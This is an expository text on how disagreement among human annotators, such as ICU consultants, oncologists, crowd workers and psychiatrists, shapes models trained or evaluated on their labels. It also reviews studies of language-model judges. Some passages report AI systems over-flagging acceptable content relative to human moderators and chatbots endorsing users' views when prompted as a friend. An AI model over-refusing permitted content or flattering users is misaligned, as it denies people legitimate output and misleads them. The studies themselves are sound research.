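The knee study compared doctors' labels with patients' reports, but doctors also differ from one another. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) tested whether models inherit these differences. They trained eleven models on the same patients by the same method, changing only the doctor who had graded the patients. The experiment is similar to the one imagined earlier for North and South hospitals, but with real doctors.

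### Sixty patients and five grades

The doctors were consultants, or senior specialists, in the intensive care unit of Glasgow's Queen Elizabeth University Hospital. Each graded the same 60 snapshots, drawn at random from about 80,000 hourly records. A snapshot consisted of six numbers: the patient's doses of adrenaline and noradrenaline (drugs that support the circulation), the concentration of oxygen the patient was breathing, the oxygen level in the blood, the average blood pressure and the heart rate. The grades ran from A, for a relatively stable patient, to E, for one whose circulation was severely unstable.

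Agreement on the Glasgow patients was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.383. Agreement this low is not unusual in medicine. The team cites earlier research that found 0.34 among pathologists judging breast lesions and 0.28 among psychiatrists diagnosing major depression.

For each consultant, the team trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. A decision tree sorts patients by a series of questions, such as whether the noradrenaline dose is above a certain level. The forests relied on different measurements. For grade A, the model trained on the consultant code-named C4 relied mostly on noradrenaline, and C2's relied mostly on oxygen concentration. A patient might no longer need noradrenaline but still be breathing 60% oxygen. A rule based on the drug would probably grade this patient A and a rule based on oxygen probably wouldn't, even though both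 doctors had read the chart correctly.

### The models' grades for Swiss patients

The team then ran all eleven models on 2,600 cases from Bern University Hospital in Switzerland. Half were readings from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died. The researchers chose Bern over the Boston database MIMIC-III because Bern's patients were closer to Glasgow's in severity. Staff had given adrenaline or noradrenaline in 40% of the Glasgow snapshots, 31.5% of the Bern admissions and 5.9% of the Boston ones.

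The models often gave the same Swiss patient different grades. Kappa averaged 0.255 across pairs of models and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. Agreement was lower on the patients who were discharged alive (Fleiss' kappa 0.174) than on those who died (0.267). Other types of model gave similar results, so the use of random forests did not cause the disagreement.

Sylolypavan and colleagues suggest that doctors agree more about who is dying than about who is ready to leave. That may be right, but the figures describe the models rather than the doctors, and the consultants gave so few E ratings that the models had few examples of the sickest patients to learn from.

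On Glasgow patients held back from training, the models matched their own doctor's grade only 50% to 77% of the time. Two models trained on separate gradings by the same doctor would also disagree with each other. The team couldn't measure that disagreement and subtract it, because each consultant graded the patients only once. Some of the low kappa therefore comes from the small training set rather than from the doctors.

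### Two consistent doctors

Consultants C2 and C8 provide better evidence of inheritance, because their models were among the best copies.

| | C2 | C8 |
|---|---|---|
| Grade C, doctor in Glasgow | 3.3% | 36.7% |
| Grade C, model in Bern | 1.4% | 12.5% |
| Grade E, doctor in Glasgow | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Grade E, model in Bern | 11.2% | 1.5% |

Doctors C2 and C8 were both easy for a model to copy, but they graded differently. C2 gave the middle grade to 2 of the 60 patients and C8 gave it to 22. On the Swiss patients, C8's model used that grade about nine times as often as C2's. The kappa between the two models was 0.27, barely above the average for all pairs.

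The difference at the top of the scale could matter more in practice. C8's model gave an E to 1.5% of 2,600 cases, or about 39, although 1,300 of the 2,600 were patients within an hour of death. C2's model gave about 291. If a hospital used grade E to summon a senior doctor, replacing C8's labels with C2's would lead to about seven times as many calls. Deciding where severe instability begins is a framing choice, and Sylolypavan and colleagues say that such differences between doctors may be valid and clinically useful. The grade E figures are fragile, though, because C8 had given that grade to only one Glasgow patient.

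### Other models trained on one clinician

Researchers have since repeated the one-model-per-expert design with medical images, usually as a baseline for a more elaborate method. Karimijafarbigloo, Khosravi and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonized Feature Conditioning and Frequency-Prompt Personalization for Multi-Rater Medical Segmentation*, used MRI scans of 170 patients with cancer of the upper throat. Four radiation oncologists had each outlined the tumours. The team trained one network on each expert's outlines and compared its outlines with all four experts' using the Dice score:

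Dice = 2 × shared area / (area of outline 1 + area of outline 2)

A score of 100% means that two outlines are identical.

| Network trained on | Score against expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 87.0 | 73.7 | 73.2 | 77.1 |
| Expert 2 | 77.7 | 79.3 | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| Expert 3 | 76.4 | 76.1 | 79.2 | 74.9 |
| Expert 4 | 80.5 | 76.1 | 77.2 | 79.9 |

In every column, the network trained on that column's expert scores highest, by about 2 to 7 points, so each network evidently learned something particular to its expert. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Preference and Ambiguity for Controllable Medical Lesion Segmentation*, found the same for three of four experts in a similar test on 120 patients. The network trained on expert 1 matched the fourth expert's outlines slightly better than the fourth expert's own network did (75.8 against 74.3).

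A model trained on a doctor's scores can also agree with that doctor less than a colleague does. In *AI-Assisted Evaluation of Colon Cleanliness in Capsule Endoscopy Videos*, Gilabert, Malagelada and colleagues (2025) had three physicians score how clearly the bowel wall was visible in 52 clips filmed by a camera the patient swallows. The first physician gave the top score to 9 clips and the second to 18. Models trained on each physician's scores agreed with that physician at kappas of 0.649, 0.645 and 0.528. Gilabert and colleagues write that every model beat the physicians' average agreement with one another, 0.546, but the third model did not. The third physician agreed more with the first physician (0.643) than with the model trained on the third physician's own scores.

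Some models agree with other experts as much as with the ones who labelled their training data. In *A deep learning model for automated identification of age-related macular degeneration atrophy*, two groups of graders judged 200 eye scans, with an agreement score of 0.65 between the groups. The model agreed about equally with both (0.57 and 0.56), although only one group had supplied its training labels. If two groups apply nearly the same rule, a model trained on one group's labels can learn little that is specific to that group.

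Models may also not learn a rater's occasional mistakes. *Fluid and White Matter Suppression contrasts MRI improves Deep Learning detection* describes a network that learned to find brain lesions from one rater's maps. Its typical score was 0.667 against an expert consensus, but 0.615 against maps by that same rater. This fits Reidsma and Carletta's simulation, in which a network did not learn random errors.

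### Voting with all the doctors or only some

A developer with eleven sets of grades usually wants one model, and the common solution is to train it on a majority vote. Sylolypavan and colleagues trained a model on the vote of all eleven consultants, and it scored 0.254 on the Swiss patients. They then repeated the vote with only the consultants whose models had matched more than 70% of their grades, a group that included C2, C4 and C8. A model trained on this vote scored 0.438, better than almost all the single-doctor models.

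The score is the F1 measure, which here equals the share of cases a model gets right. The Bern records contain no grades from A to E, so the team counted A as the right answer for every patient who left alive and E for every patient who died. Grading all 2,600 patients A would score 0.50, which is higher than either model's score.

This scoring always counts B, C and D as wrong, which penalises cautious doctors and may also penalise large votes. Suppose a patient is discharged alive after four of the eleven doctors grade them A, five B and two C. The most common grade is B, so the full vote is wrong, but a vote among three of the doctors who chose A would be right. Of the eleven models, C2's and C4's recognised the most live discharges. The filtered vote may therefore have won partly because it gave more weight to doctors who used A freely.

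A second experiment supports this suspicion. The team took five hourly readings from each of 1,064 Swiss patients, turned the grades into numbers from 1 to 5 and averaged them, with more weight on the later hours. For example, a patient graded B, B, C, C and C would average 2.8:

0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.8

Under a strict reading, only an average of exactly 1 counted as a prediction of discharge, and only an average above 4 as a prediction of death. Under a lenient reading, 3 or less meant discharge and 4 or more meant death, so this patient would count as a predicted discharge. Every consultant's model scored better under the lenient reading, and the filtered vote then scored only slightly better than the full vote. The models' agreement on patients who died also rose from 0.326 to 0.579, solely because the cut-offs changed.

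Death is also an awkward substitute for grade E because doctors sometimes stop the drugs when a patient can't recover, so the last readings before death may include no adrenaline. This may explain a result that surprised the researchers. For most of the consultants, the model's grade five hours before the outcome predicted it better than the grade one hour before.

### What learnability rewards

Sylolypavan and colleagues filtered on a property they call "learnability", which is how easily a model can reproduce a doctor's grading. They measured it with five-fold cross-validation, training a model on 48 of the 60 patients, predicting the doctor's grades for the other 12, and repeating this until every patient had been in the test group. They propose that developers exclude doctors who score below a threshold before taking any vote.

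A careless doctor will score badly, but a careful one may too. Suppose a doctor accepts a fast heart rate in a patient on no drugs, but worries about the same rate when the blood pressure is low and the oxygen concentration is high. Sixty patients may include only two or three such cases, so the model will miss the pattern and the filter may remove this doctor. The filter may also keep a doctor whose grades taught the model little. If a doctor grades 45 of the 60 patients A, a model that always answers A would match 75% of the grades and pass the threshold without having learned anything about medicine.

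Liu and colleagues trained four networks, each on one expert's outlines, and the fourth expert's network matched its own expert least well. They attribute this to the expert's smaller outlines, since small targets are harder to learn. Drawing a tumour tightly isn't a mistake, but a filter that removes experts whose labels are hard to learn would remove that expert first. In Karimijafarbigloo and colleagues' larger test, the network for expert 4 had the second-best match with its own expert. If the two teams numbered the experts in the same way, the ranking depended on the patients and the training as well as on the expert.

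Agreement also depends on the type of model. Gilabert and colleagues tried several types on the same clips and scores, and the average agreement with the physicians was 0.607 for random forests but 0.370 for logistic regression, a simpler method. The same physician's scores may therefore seem erratic under one type of model but consistent under another.

Experience could lower a doctor's agreement with the consensus. In *AI-assisted assessment of bowel preparation from patient-generated images for pre-procedure triage*, a graduate student agreed best with the consensus of three raters. The researchers suggest that the student followed the written criteria closely, while experienced clinicians may have relied on overall impressions. The result is partly circular because the student's votes helped form the consensus.

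A filter could also favour people who think like the majority. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 methods of predicting individual annotators' ratings on 46 sets of texts. The methods generally did worse on annotators who disagreed with others, but the amount a person had annotated made no significant difference. These methods learn from many people together, so they can use information from the majority to predict its members. Each Glasgow model learned from one doctor, which should reduce this problem.

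With only 60 patients, the threshold is also imprecise. If a doctor's model matches 70% of the grades, the true figure could be anywhere from about 58% to 82% because of sampling error. Asking doctors to grade some patients twice, as Sylolypavan and colleagues plan to do, would distinguish careless grading from complicated grading.

### Is there a super expert?

Instead of taking a vote, a developer could use the labels of the best doctor or let a senior colleague settle disputes. Sylolypavan and colleagues conclude that such a "super expert" may not exist in intensive care. They couldn't test this directly because the consultants were anonymous and the researchers didn't know who was senior. They reasoned that if some doctors were reliably better, the models that best matched their own doctors in Glasgow should also do best in Bern.

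The correlation between the two scores was 0.51 in the main test. In the second experiment it was 0.64 under the strict reading and −0.51 under the lenient one. We can't learn much about doctors from a result that changes sign with the scoring rule. With only eleven doctors, a measured correlation of 0.51 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.85. The reasoning is also weak, because matching Glasgow grades measures how predictable a doctor is. An excellent consultant with a subtle rule could score lower than a poor one who looked only at heart rate.

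Studies that recorded clinicians' experience found mixed results. *Clinicians' Agreement on Extrapulmonary Radiographic Findings in Chest X-Rays* found no significant difference in overall agreement between experience levels, though some pairs of novice and experienced readers used the labels differently. In *GastroHUN an Endoscopy Dataset of Complete Systematic Screening Protocol for the Stomach*, Bravo, Frias and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model on each of four doctors' labels for parts of the stomach. Two of the doctors were trainees who had documented about 500 procedures on average, and two were gastroenterologists with at least 1,000 each. The four models scored between 82.9 and 84.8. The highest score came from a model trained on a gastroenterologist's labels, and the second highest from one trained on a trainee's.

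Training only on images where two doctors agreed worked better than training on any one doctor's labels. Training on the two trainees' agreed labels gave a score of 87.1, compared with 85.7 for the two gastroenterologists'. But Bravo and colleagues tested the models only on images that all four doctors had labelled identically, so the test couldn't show whose judgement was better on disputed images.

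Some experts are clearly better than others when a task has an agreed answer. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 written cases into three levels of heart risk defined by European guidelines. Their agreement with the adjudicated answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, and a developer would have good reason to prefer the clinician at 0.93. Sylolypavan and colleagues had no such answers for their 60 patients. They also didn't know what had happened to the patients, and couldn't find out because the records were anonymous.

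## Labelling facts or judging rule violations

The Glasgow study asked every doctor the same question and compared the doctors. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) instead recruited all their annotators from one crowd-work website, varied the question, and trained models on the answers.

One group answered factual questions, such as whether a dog in a photograph is large. The team then used if-then rules to turn the answers into verdicts (if the dog is large, it breaks the pet code) and called these descriptive labels. The other group read the code and judged directly whether the dog broke it, which produced normative labels. Since the code depends only on the listed features, the two methods should give the same verdicts.

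The idea for the study came from an earlier project on how models could justify their predictions, according to MIT News' *Study: AI models fail to reproduce human judgements about rule violations*. While collecting data for that project, the researchers noticed that people sometimes answered the two kinds of question differently.

### Four invented codes

The team wrote four codes based on real ones. An item breaks a code if it has any of three features.

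| Code | Features that break it | Extra violations from descriptive labels |
|---|---|---|
| Dress | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or skirt | Under 8 points |
| School meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15–20 points |
| Pets | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive | 15–20 points |
| Online comments | Negative about race, religion or similar traits; threatening; obscene | Under 8 points |

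For each code, the researchers took 2,000 photographs or comments from existing datasets and collected 20 labels per item from each group. People labelling features never saw the code. People judging violations also ticked the features that justified their verdict.

The table's last column gives the average difference between the groups in the percentage of people whose answers amounted to a violation. Descriptive labels amounted to violations more often on average under all four codes, though not on every item. The average absolute difference was about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and 20 for meals and pets.

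The team also tested each item separately. The two groups differed significantly on 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments, which is no more than chance could produce at the usual 5% threshold. Among meals on which the people labelling features disagreed with each other, the figure was 63%. The researchers had chosen items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so a random sample of school lunches would probably show a smaller gap.

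### A borderline dog

As a made-up example, suppose one of the photographs shows a boxer dog standing on a lawn. Of the 20 people labelling features, 12 call it large, one other person thinks it looks aggressive, and nobody thinks it badly groomed. Under the if-then rule, these answers count as 13 violations out of 20, or 65%. Of the 20 people who read the pet code, 9 say that the dog breaks it, or 45%. A majority vote would therefore ban the dog if it were based on the feature labels, but admit it if it were based on the judgments of people who read the code.

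A difference of 13 to 9 is too small to be significant with so few people, so this boxer would not count towards the percentage of items that differ significantly. A model would still learn from the difference, because Balagopalan and colleagues trained on the individual labels. Training would move its predictions for dogs like this one towards 0.65 under the first method and 0.45 under the second.

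### Adding context

People who know the pet code also know that the dog will live in a flat, where a boxer may seem larger than it would on a lawn. To test whether this knowledge explained the gap, the team asked a third group the factual questions with a description of the setting. For example, they asked people to identify features to evaluate whether the dogs "would not be out of place in small indoor spaces".

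The gap remained under all four codes. For meals and pets, the third group's labels did not differ significantly on average from those of the group without context. For comments, the share of items with a significant difference rose from about 4% to 10% with context.

Knowing the setting is therefore not enough to make people label features as they would judge violations. But the third group didn't know the code or that their answers would decide a verdict, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing one from the effect of knowing the other.

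Two other checks did not explain the gap. Asking whether an item complied with the code, instead of whether it violated the code, made no significant difference, and neither did asking for the verdict after the features instead of before them.

### Three questions or one

Under the if-then rule, a "yes" to any of three questions counts as a violation. If someone ticks "yes" by mistake 5% of the time, the rule will wrongly flag an innocent item about 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³), compared with 5% for a single direct question. Careless clicking could therefore account for some of the gap.

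This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because people judging violations were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features. But that evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone who has just decided that a boxer is allowed has little reason to tick "large" as a justification.

Language models also become stricter when a rule combines many separate answers. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had Claude models judge whether responses were faithful to their source documents. When a response had to pass ten separate checks, the judge passed 41% of the responses that human annotators considered faithful. It passed 75% when it read the same checks as one paragraph and gave an overall verdict, and 81% when it judged without any checks.

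The format mattered much less in the main task, grading security reports. Hand-written checks that covered only what the task required passed about 96% of correct reports as a list and 98% as a paragraph. On the source documents, by contrast, one check allowed no inference beyond the text and failed about half of the faithful answers to questions.

### The cost of a wrong accusation

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could harm someone. Decision theory gives a simple version of this idea. If p is the probability that the dog really counts as large, a person who wants to minimise expected harm should report a violation only when:

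p > cost of a false accusation / (cost of a false accusation + cost of a missed violation)

When both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and someone who is 60% sure the boxer is large will call it large. If banning an acceptable dog is twice as bad as admitting an unacceptable one, the threshold rises to 67%, and the same person, still 60% sure, will let it in. The higher threshold would explain why the groups differed most on borderline items, but the team told MIT News that they hadn't tested what caused the gap.

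People may also consider a rule's purpose when judging whether someone has broken it. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) asked 115 people about cases such as a blind man who takes a well-trained guide dog into a restaurant with a "no dogs" rule, meant to prevent disturbance by unruly pets. Both the wording and the purpose of a rule affected people's judgements. They also affected the judgements of the four language models tested, even on cases written after the models' training data ended. By the same reasoning, someone might agree that a calm old boxer dog is large and still consider it suitable for a flat.

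### What the trained models learned

For each code, Balagopalan and colleagues trained one model on descriptive labels and another on normative labels. They used ResNet-50, a standard image network, for the photographs and ALBERT, a small language model, for the comments. They then compared the models' predictions on items held back from training with the verdicts of people who had read the code.

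The models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate under all four codes and wrongly reported more violations. Using these labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20% to 40% label noise to the training data, or removing 50% to 95% of the data. More labels of the same kind would average out random noise, but not the harsher standard.

The choice of labels also seemed to matter more than the choice of model. On comments, switching ALBERT from descriptive to normative labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while replacing it with the larger BERT and keeping the descriptive labels improved accuracy by 2.1%. But results on comments varied a lot between training runs, and the ranking of ALBERT and BERT sometimes reversed.

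The test favoured the normative models because its answers came from people doing the same task as those who had labelled the models' training data. That is fair if the aim is to reproduce people's verdicts, but the test doesn't show that those verdicts are right. A landlord who wants to apply a size limit identically to every tenant might prefer the factual labels, though actual measurements would be better still.

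### Reusing factual labels

Developers often reuse existing datasets because new labels are expensive. Balagopalan and colleagues found that developers had turned factual labels into judgements in systems for enforcing construction-site dress codes, rules against toxic comments and online exam rules. They strongly suspect that this is standard practice, but couldn't prove it because developers disclose so little about how they collect labels.

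MIT News suggests that the same problem could lead to higher bail or longer sentences if courts use models to predict reoffending. The experiment doesn't directly support this, because such models can learn from records of later arrests, which have their own biases but aren't annotators' answers to factual questions.

Even a dataset's documentation can mislead, because researchers use "descriptive" in two ways. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call a dataset descriptive if it records annotators' own beliefs, and prescriptive if annotators apply one belief set out in guidelines. If an annotator uses a platform's definition to mark comments as hateful, the labels are prescriptive by Röttger and Vidgen's definition. Balagopalan and colleagues would still call them descriptive, because nobody asked the annotator whether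 the comments broke the platform's rules.

A developer who already has factual labels might not need to replace them all. Balagopalan's team proposed further training on a small number of normative labels but hadn't tried it. Asgari and colleagues tested a related remedy by showing a language model 48 responses with people's pass-or-fail verdicts and asking it to revise the ten checks. The share of faithful new responses that passed rose from 43% to 71%, and the checks caught almost as many unfaithful ones as before. But when the model then reviewed the checks again without any verdicts, the share fell to 46%.

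### Language models as annotators

Factual labels can also come closer to people's judgements if they record degrees and exceptions. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) had GPT-4.1 score online texts from 0 to 10 on six features without seeing the moderation rules. They then used formulas to turn the scores into verdicts. Under the rule against harmful intent, for instance, a text was unsafe only if it had a harmful theme, approved of the harm, and scored at least three points higher for approval than for neutrality. A text that quoted a threat in order to condemn it would therefore pass.

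Five people with research backgrounds in language processing judged 200 of the texts directly. Their majority verdict matched the formulas' on 82%, 84% and 98% of texts under the three rules. The researchers had chosen moderate cut-offs for the formulas, so this agreement shows that factual labels can work with a suitable formula, not that they usually do.

Language models asked for a direct verdict can still be strict. When Zhang and colleagues gave four models the rule against offensive wording, the models mostly erred by flagging texts that the formula had passed, such as mild or joking uses of rude words. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) found that models given only short definitions of harmful content flagged far more posts on the social network Bluesky than human annotators did. The annotators were the researchers themselves rather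 than professional moderators. Adding detailed rules, including exceptions, roughly halved the models' flagging rates.

### Would experts show the same gap?

The four-code experiment used crowd workers and invented rules, so it did not test whether its results hold for judges or doctors. Balagopalan's team told MIT News that they wanted to repeat the experiment with such experts.

Research on legal judgement is suggestive but conflicting. *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey experiment at 15 sites in which legal experts were more inclined than laypeople to set aside their moral views of an act when deciding whether it broke a rule. If moral views cause some of the leniency, lawyers should show a smaller gap.

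Yet judges don't always apply a rule mechanically, even when the facts are settled. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that other researchers had put to 61 US federal judges. A car crash had injured a passenger, and the judge had to decide which of two states' laws applied. The file already included findings of fact. GPT-5 chose the legally indicated state every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. The law was a flexible standard in half of the versions, so some of the judges' departures may have been legitimate discretion. A developer who used if-then logic to convert the facts into verdicts would get labels that resembled GPT-5's much more than the judges'.

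Doctors could show the opposite gap. One group could mark whether Mrs Smith's temperature is low while another decides whether she needs warming. Missing a patient in danger is usually worse than a false alarm. If it is twice as bad, the threshold for acting falls from a 50% chance that she needs warming to 33%, so the second group would say yes more often than the first.

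## Three psychiatrists rating chatbot replies

Developers also ask doctors to rate chatbot replies to people who describe symptoms or distress, and use the ratings to train and test models. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found that psychiatrists with the same instructions mostly did not give similar scores to the same replies.

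### 360 replies and eight factors

The team wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and ADHD. The messages varied in severity and directness. A heavy drinker might say outright that the hangovers were killing them, or only mention that their after-work routine had become more elaborate. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered every message, which made 360 replies.

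Three certified psychiatrists, whom the team calls A, B and C, scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors without knowing which model had written it. A had 4 years of clinical experience, B had 13 and C had 8. In a 90-minute calibration session beforehand, they reviewed the scales, rated practice examples and discussed their differences.

| Factor | Agreement | A's average | B's average | C's average |
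|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |
| Practical steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Boundaries | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |

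The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation. It was below 0.40 on every factor, which is poor by the guideline the team used. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the correlations to between 0.22 and 0.56, still below the guideline's 0.60 threshold for good agreement.

The replies may explain part of this. If most of them are decent, they differ little in quality, and small disagreements make up a large share of the variation. A's averages were above 4 on six of the eight factors. Adding some deliberately bad replies would probably have raised the agreement figures, even if the psychiatrists' standards stayed the same. But random errors can't explain why A scored a reply higher than C in 52% of comparisons and lower in only 15%.

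### Three outlooks

The team interviewed each psychiatrist afterwards. Psychiatrist A put safety first and asked of every reply, "could this hurt someone?" A generally passed replies that avoided direct harm, even if they did little else for the user. B cared most about whether a reply would lead someone to seek help, and failed a safe reply if it was so cold that "the person closes the chat and doesn't try again". C stressed cultural context, because a reply that suits one community may be wrong for another, and a chatbot can't determine how isolated a user is or whom they could turn to.

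Jafari and colleagues argue that these outlooks, all legitimate in psychiatry, produced the disagreement. The interviews are only moderate evidence for this, because the researchers analysed them to explain patterns they had already found in the ratings. With one psychiatrist per outlook, it's also impossible to separate the effect of the outlook from that of the person's specialism or general strictness. The researchers acknowledge that each psychiatrist's existing views on using AI for mental health support also influenced the ratings. A stronger test would be to recruit, say, ten psychiatrists with each outlook and check whether those who share one agree more with each other than with the rest.

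### Must a chatbot say it is an AI?

The boundaries factor covers how clearly a reply states the model's limits and advises professional help. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies (92%). In the interview, C explained that a reply earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI, not a professional. C was surprised that so few did. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

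C gave a 2 to 92% of all replies and to 96% of the replies that A gave a 4. Jafari and colleagues present the second figure as a sign of different standards, but it adds little to the first.

They also report a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.203 for boundaries, meaning that agreement was worse than chance. It would be easy to conclude that the psychiatrists ranked the replies in opposite orders, but a difference in strictness is enough to produce a negative alpha. Suppose A and B gave every reply a 4 and C gave every reply a 2. For each reply, two of the three pairs of ratings would differ. If someone shuffled all the ratings together and drew pairs at random, only four in nine would differ. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of these two numbers:

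α = 1 − (2/3) / (4/9) = −0.5

Yet none of the three would have ranked any reply above another.

The wording of the scale probably contributed to the dispute. A score of 2 meant "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", while a 4 required the reply to state the model's role clearly and recommend professional care where warranted. A reply that recommends a doctor and makes no diagnosis, but doesn't disclose that it comes from an AI, partly fits both descriptions. C seems to have based the score on the missing disclaimer, and A on the recommendation.

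Jafari and colleagues call this an "irreducible normative conflict". That may be true of the disagreement over whether chatbots should remind people that they are talking to an AI. But the psychiatrists would probably have agreed on the factual questions of whether a reply mentions being an AI and whether it recommends professional help. The developer would then have to decide openly how much each matters.

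### What an average hides

Suppose a user writes about drinking too much, and the chatbot warmly suggests cutting down and seeing a doctor, without mentioning that it is an AI. Psychiatrists A and B give the reply a 4 for boundaries and C gives it a 2, for an average of 3.33. On their scale, a 3 means a partial disclaimer combined with slightly pushy advice, which does not describe this reply. If the developer accepts replies that average at least 3, this one passes, as A and B would want, but a cut-off of 3.5 would reject it, as C would want. Whoever picks the cut-off therefore decides which view prevails, perhaps without knowing that the psychiatrists disagreed.

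Averaging the experts' scores can also create a rule that none of them holds. Suppose that adding a reminder raises C's boundaries score from 2 to 4 and leaves A's and B's unchanged, but makes the reply a little colder, so all three lower their empathy scores. The table shows how each psychiatrist's total for the two factors would change.

| Loss of empathy | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
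| Half a point | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 | +0.17 |
| One point | −1 | −1 | +1 | −0.33 |

A and B would leave the reminder out in both cases, and C would include it in both. A chatbot trained to maximise their average rating would include it when it lowers warmth by half a point and omit it when it lowers warmth by a full point. None of the psychiatrists proposed this, though it may be a tolerable compromise.

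### From ratings to a trained chatbot

Jafari and colleagues showed that the three psychiatrists disagreed in their ratings, which could be used to train a chatbot. They didn't train a model on those ratings, so their study doesn't show what a chatbot would learn from them. The Glasgow researchers, by contrast, trained a separate model on each doctor's grades.

Preference training might remove some of the disagreement, because a psychiatrist who scores every reply one point lower than a colleague would still make the same choices between replies. But it could also erase C's standard. If two replies were picked at random, C would have given both a 2 about 85% of the time, and so would have no preference between them on boundaries. The outcome would then depend on A and B, or on other factors such as empathy. Averaging the scores would at least keep a diluted version of C's view.

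The study was also small, with only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States. Each scored each reply only once, so we don't know how consistently they would have rated the same reply again. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration would help, because long discussions may produce conformity instead of independent judgement. That worry is reasonable, but one 90-minute calibration session can't show that a longer one would fail. The researchers describe their result as an "existence proof" and call for other panels to repeat it.

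### The harm scales and the most disputed topics

The paper is inconsistent about whether a higher harm score means more harm or less. In the instructions to raters, a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm and a 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely. But Jafari and colleagues write in their discussion of the results that higher harm scores indicate more potential harm. C gave the highest scores on both harm factors, so they conclude that C found the replies more dangerous than A and B did, as well as less helpful.

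The instructions are much more likely to be right. The psychiatrists had them on screen beside every reply, and the paper's description of the method also gives 5 as the best score on every factor. If 5 meant the most harm, all three psychiatrists would have rated ordinary replies from leading chatbots as close to the worst possible.

On a scale where 5 is safest, C rated the replies as safer than A did, though A was the psychiatrist who put safety first. Without the boundaries factor, C's average is 3.85, slightly above B's 3.79, so C no longer looks generally strict.

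The researchers also write that replies about suicide and self-harm divided the psychiatrists more than any other category. They measured disagreement as the average distance between each rating and the mean of the three psychiatrists' ratings. But in their table, replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations have the highest figure, 0.602, followed by suicidal ideation at 0.598, self-harm at 0.566 and delusions at 0.564. The other six categories range from 0.495 down to 0.461 for ADHD.

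With 36 replies per category, the difference between 0.602 and 0.598 is too small to mean anything, though replies about suicide and self-harm make up seven of the ten most disputed. The safest reading is that the psychiatrists disagreed more about psychosis, suicide and self-harm than about the other topics, by about a tenth of a point on average.

### Agreement on narrower questions

Clinically trained raters can agree much more closely than this. For *What Users Cannot See* (2026), Chi, Ganesan and colleagues recruited two raters from a university's counselling programme to assess 60 chatbot replies to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. The raters recorded whether each reply contained each of nine behaviours and, if so, how strongly, rather than judging how good the reply was. The behaviours fall into three groups: soothing the user, reframing the situation,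 and endorsing the user's own view of it.

The psychiatrists agreed closely on soothing (a kappa of 0.80) and fairly closely on reframing (0.69), but much less on endorsement (0.40). Suppose someone writes that their sister missed a call because she doesn't care, and the chatbot answers that being ignored must hurt. One rater could take the reply as sympathy, and another as agreement that the sister ignored them.

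Raters may therefore agree more when asked what a reply does instead of how good it is. But the two raters came from the same programme and may have shared habits. The sample was also small, so the true kappa for endorsement could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. Chi and colleagues also chose replies that ranged from low to high endorsement, and a wider range tends to raise kappa.

The counselling raters found that a model endorsed users' views more when told to act as a close friend than when told to act as a therapist. Yet 94 members of the public rated the two kinds of reply about equally helpful. Even when asked to look for endorsement, they found, by majority vote, only 18 of the 30 instances that both trained raters had marked. Training on helpfulness ratings alone would probably do little to discourage such endorsement.

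Researchers also use clinicians' scores to check AI judges, and averaging can hide disagreement there too. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues had three people with psychiatric training rate ten replies to each of 1,000 conversations. The team averaged each chatbot's scores across all the conversations before comparing them with the scores from four AI judges. An AI judge could therefore agree with the experts on which chatbot shows more empathy while disagreeing with them about many individual replies.

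### The physicians behind HealthBench

OpenAI's health test, HealthBench, includes criteria for replies and physicians' judgements of whether particular replies met 34 of those criteria. OpenAI used these judgements to check its automatic grader, GPT-4.1. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that the grader agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, between 55% and 75% of the time.

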